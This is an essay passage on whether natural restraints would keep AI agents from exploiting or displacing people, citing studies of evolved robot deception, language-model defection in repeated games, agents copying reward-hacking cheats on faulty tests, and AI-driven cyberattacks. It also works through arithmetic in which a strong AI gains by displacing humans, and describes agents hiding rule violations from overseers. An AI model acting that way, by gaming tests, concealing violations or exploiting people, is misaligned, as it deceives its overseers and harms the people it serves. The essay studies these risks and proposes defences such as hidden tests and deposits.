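An AI agent can be an adversary as well as lose to one, as KataGo did. Some optimists argue from how species treat each other that this is unlikely to end in disaster for people. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. Jellyfish and swimmers can hurt each other and mostly keep apart. People ignore nearly all plankton. Even predators sometimes hold back, as Ethiopian wolves do when they rarely attack young gelada monkeys, which would be easy prey. In 2015 Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts among grazing geladas, compared with 25% elsewhere. If most species trade with, avoid or ignore each other, an AI whose goals differ from ours should probably do one of these too.

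One objection is that AI may become far more capable than any animal. The optimists reply that greater ability would make it easier for AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or trade with them, so ability alone is no reason to expect destruction. They don't claim that a catastrophe is impossible, and they accept that indifference can kill, as it has killed many rainforest species.

### From most species to one pair

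The argument is weakest where it moves from most pairs of species to a particular pair. Suppose a powerful species shares the planet with 10,000 others. It has no use for the land or food of 9,900 of them, and of the 100 whose land or food it wants, 60 decline sharply. More than 99% of its relationships are harmless, yet a species whose land or food it wants has a 60% chance of declining sharply. We therefore need to know which group people would belong to. AI systems use electricity, land and computer chips that people also want, and people can switch them off. Plankton have no such power over other species, so relationships with them are a poor guide to how an AI would treat us.

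The pairs that exist today are also a biased sample, because they exclude species that people have already wiped out. The moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, disappeared within about two centuries of people's arrival.

Greater ability may also help conquest more than it helps trade. Suppose people provide an AI with services worth 100 units, and it could take resources worth 50 by displacing them. A weak AI that can't replace the services, and would lose 80 units in the conflict, does far better by trading. A strong AI might be able to replace the services using 20 units and lose only 10 in the conflict. It would then get 50 + 100 − 20 − 10 = 120 units by displacing people and 100 by trading. The optimists could reply that a stronger AI would also find new ways to trade. But even if these raised the value of people's services to 130, the AI would get more by trading only if replacing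 them took more than 40 units. The result depends on whether people can offer something that an AI would need a lot of resources to make for itself, or couldn't make at all.

Working horses lost that kind of advantage. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and trucks had replaced most of them. This happened without any hostility toward horses. Survival as a species is also a low standard. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people find them useful, but those raised for meat usually live for only several weeks.

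### Selection among AI agents

The pessimistic argument also comes from evolution, but it concerns selection among AIs. Developers make many versions, companies copy the ones that perform best, and the rest disappear. An agent that breaks a rule whenever nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may perform better. Competition pushes companies to use such agents and to check them less. Over many generations, the most common agents would be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, even if nobody intended this.

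Selection could also work much faster on AI agents than on animals. A variant that does 2% better than its rivals in each generation needs about 232 generations to grow from 1% of a population to half of it. That is about 5,800 years for people, but about four and a half years for software that companies replace weekly.

However, people choose which AIs to copy, which makes the process closer to breeding than to natural selection. Breeders have produced dogs that are much gentler with people than wolves are. The comparison fails, and the pessimistic argument is strongest, when an agent hides its violations, because people can select only for what they can see and the agent looks as good to them as an honest one.

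People also disagree about whether AIs would evolve honesty. Animals evolved both honesty and deception by living among others, so AIs trained together might develop both too. A sceptic would reply that honesty evolved where group members could punish lying, and that a single AI trained to win people's approval faces no such group. Even if AIs became honest with each other, they might not be honest with people.

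Experiments with robots support part of this reply. In 2007 Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved groups of ten small robots that searched for food and could flash a light. Each new generation used randomly altered copies of the best performers' control programs. Honest signals about food evolved readily when group members were genetically similar and selection acted on whole groups. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved misleading signals and their groups did worse.

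In 2009 Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller described how competing robots evolved to withhold information. At first the robots flashed at random. Since successful robots gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, and others used it to find the food. There wasn't room for every robot at the food, so selection favoured those that flashed less near it. But they never stopped completely. Once the light revealed little, other robots responded to it less, so a robot gained little by flashing even less. This is another case of frequency dependence, and it preserved some of the information in the light even though the robots didn't evolve to be honest.

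Honesty does not always need group selection. Punishment can also keep signals honest, as it does among sparrows, and people who check an AI's answers can punish its lies if they catch enough of them.

Predation can also evolve without anyone rewarding it. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated worlds whose populations could exceed 60,000 agents. The researchers set no goal for the agents. Each agent had its own small neural network and needed water, energy and a material called biomass to survive and reproduce. Its offspring received a slightly altered copy of the network. An attack killed every agent in the nine squares in front of the attacker, and the victims' resources fell to the ground, where the attacker could eat them.

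In these worlds, agents that could see attacked fairly rarely but made about 75 kills per 100 attacks. Blind agents attacked more often and less precisely, though they sometimes had high kill rates too, probably because they crowded together. The researchers built in the ability to attack, so only skill in using it evolved. Agents had no action for helping a neighbour, so the simulation can't show whether cooperation would have done better. It does show that attacks can be rare because attackers have become good at them, so a low number of attacks is poor evidence for premise 5.

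### The cost of faking

AI weakens many signals that used to be hard to fake. A long, careful letter once showed that someone had spent an afternoon on it, but an AI agent can now write a thousand such letters in that time.

Computers also allow some signals that are far harder to fake than anything in nature. The owner of a secret key can put a digital signature on a message with very little computing, while forging it without the key would take an impractical amount. This is an example of the honest, free signal in the first row of the earlier table, with an enormous loss for the faker. But a signature proves only that the sender has the key. It doesn't show what the sender intends, or whether somebody has replaced the model that uses the key. The restraint on faking therefore holds for an agent's identity but hardly at all for its claims about itself.

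### Meeting again

Language models also respond to the chance of meeting again, although not all in the same way. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They told the models the chance that a game would end after each round. A tournament began with two copies each of 12 players. After each phase, successful players multiplied and poor ones disappeared.

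| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With the payoffs in these games, tit-for-tat can hold out against constant defection only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Gemini's behaviour fits this well. In the last condition it nearly always defected, and its two copies grew to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and both models are now old. But the result illustrates how selection could remove a model that its developers had trained to cooperate. It also shows that exploitation can appear quickly, without generations of evolution, because Gemini became a defector when it was given different information about when the game would end.

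In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models from three companies. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of prompt, giving 12 combinations of model and prompt. The strategies played games of 1,000 rounds. Each simulation started with 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, and agents with higher payoffs left more copies until only one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 simulations for each combination and starting mix. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

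| Aggressive agents at the start | Random errors | Runs that ended all aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% of moves | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% of moves | 52–77% |

The ranges cover the 12 combinations. If selection had no effect, aggression should take over in about a third of runs in the first two rows and two thirds in the others. Without errors, aggression always took over less often than that, and from the even start, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations. Neutral agents won narrowly in the other two, and most of them also cooperated. This is good support for premise 4 in long games. Errors removed much of cooperation's advantage, as they can for tit-for-tat.

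Zúñiga Bolívar asked for aggressive strategies, so the results don't show how often a model would choose aggression on its own. But a model can easily get better at aggression. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its strategies, the share of runs that ended in aggression rose from 12% to 59%. These runs started with eight aggressive agents and had no errors.

In these games, players can't leave. A real AI agent may stop after one task, and its owner can start another copy under a new name, so a victim may have almost no chance of meeting the same agent again. The company that owns the agent is more likely to be there next time, so this restraint can still work if the victim can identify the company.

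### Recognizing a partner

In Morozov and Feigel's model, cooperation depended on players recognizing their opponents. Copies of one AI model behave much alike, so if one cheats, its victims learn something about all of them, an advantage that recognition lacks among animals. But an agent can change its name or imitate another model's style, and the model behind a familiar name may have been replaced.

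However, knowing who the opponent is doesn't always help cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The networks had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent they faced, and they came to cooperate reliably. Networks that were told who the opponent was ended up defecting, as did networks trained only against another learner.

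Weis and colleagues explain this with extortion, the kind of strategy that Press and Dyson described. A network that faces many kinds of opponent learns to adapt during a game, which makes it open to extortion. The researchers confirmed this by freezing an adaptable network and training a second one against it. The second network learned to extort the first. When two such extortioners then played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. A network that knows its opponent from the start has less need to adapt, so this pressure doesn't develop.

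Cooperation here grew out of attempts at exploitation, and it needed two players with equal power to hurt each other. The networks were also tiny compared with language models. The result is encouraging for agents that meet as equals, but it doesn't show what happens when one side can adapt and the other can't retaliate. It also suggests that giving agents name tags won't be enough to make them cooperate.

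### Sanctions and bad examples

People control the electricity and computers that AI agents need, just as a soybean plant controls its bacteria's supplies, and they can shut down an agent that cheats. This restraint works as long as people keep that control and can tell which agent cheated. But shutting down one copy of an agent does little harm to the thousands of others, which don't necessarily learn from its punishment.

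Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see how cheating spreads. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass a particular test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several experiments.

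| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| The same, but an audit had reversed it and penalized the cheat | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Most agents still cheated after reading that a teammate had been penalized for it. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat they can see also shows them how to do it. The second explanation would account for why agents also copied rejected cheats. When a client chases a cleaner fish that bit it, the fish that cheated is punished and learns from it. The agents in these experiments had only read about another agent's penalty.

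Cheating also spread between neighbours. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In another experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again in 70% of cases if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Restarting agents seems to limit repeated cheating, but it would also erase anything they had learned from being punished.

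Other models behaved differently. After one cheat was accepted, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Training evidently matters a lot. But these were all programming tasks with a faulty test, and a model that resists this cheat may still cheat in another way.

### Cheaper attacks and victims that adapt

Hunting takes effort, and a lion that has eaten stops hunting for a while. These limits protect prey, but they don't protect people very well from AI agents. Suppose a break-in would bring an attacker £5,000. If each attempt costs £50 of a skilled person's time, attacks are profitable only when more than one attempt in 100 succeeds. If an agent can make the attempt for £1, one success in 5,000 is enough to break even. More victims are then worth attacking, and the attacker can run as many copies of the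 agent as they can afford.

This seems to have begun. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a rise in such attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organizations in several sectors had reported attacks by AI agents. The attackers combined software written for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly and learned from failures immediately.

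Martin gives no figure for the rise, so we can't tell how large it is. The agency also found that the weaknesses the agents exploited were not new, and thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents were easy to detect because they made a lot of noise, although later ones may be stealthier. Old mistakes became more dangerous because they became easier to find. An exposed key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. Premise 2 depends on exploitation taking a lot of effort, which is becoming less true here.

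Victims can also adapt, and much faster than animals. Guam's birds could not copy a defence from one another, but a software company can send the same repair to millions of computers in a day. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that large companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. At that time, in early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but the warning of a marked rise came three weeks later.

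Attackers may still have the advantage for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times without much harm to its owner, while a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong computer could stop a hospital from working. This resembles the life-dinner principle, except that the side with less to lose can now practise far more. Victims can still restrain AI agents by adapting, but this protects only the victims that install the repairs.

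### Rebuilding the restraints

Several of these restraints fail because an agent can easily abandon its name. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that, without a trusted authority to issue identities, one participant in a network can usually pose as many participants. With lasting identities, an agent or its owner would have to face the consequences of the agent's past behaviour.

The economists' alternative is to put anyone with a new name at a disadvantage. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved in 2001 that much cooperation can survive even when people can change names freely, if newcomers are treated poorly until they earn a reputation. Honest newcomers suffer too, but no other arrangement in the model does much better as long as new names are free. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers, but it would exclude some who can't afford it.

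A deposit works in a similar way. Suppose an agent would gain 90 units by cheating and lose a deposit of 200 if caught. Cheating is unprofitable on average if the chance of being caught is above 45%. If there is no deposit and the agent can take a new name for free, cheating is profitable even if everyone finds out. The agent's owner should pay the deposit, because a copy of the agent that has stopped running can't be hurt by losing it.

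Most evidence that reputation works comes from people. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reported in 2010 that after an eBay seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Some evidence also comes from language models. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had models play a game in which each donor learned how the recipient had treated earlier partners. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents came to cooperate much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. When agents could also give up some of their own resources to punish others, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two models did not benefit. Reputation and penalties therefore help some models, so a designer would need to test them with the model that will be used.

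Vaid's experiments suggest measures for teams of agents that take fewer resources. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see, which would also make cheating harder. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help too, but this still needs testing.

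Reputation deters cheating least when an agent is about to leave the market. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers got more negative ratings than usual just before they left, which suggests that some of them cheated their last customers. An agent's owner could do the same, using the agent's good reputation to commit one large fraud. A deposit would discourage this better if the market held it for some months after the agent's last job, so that buyers had time to find out whether they had been cheated.
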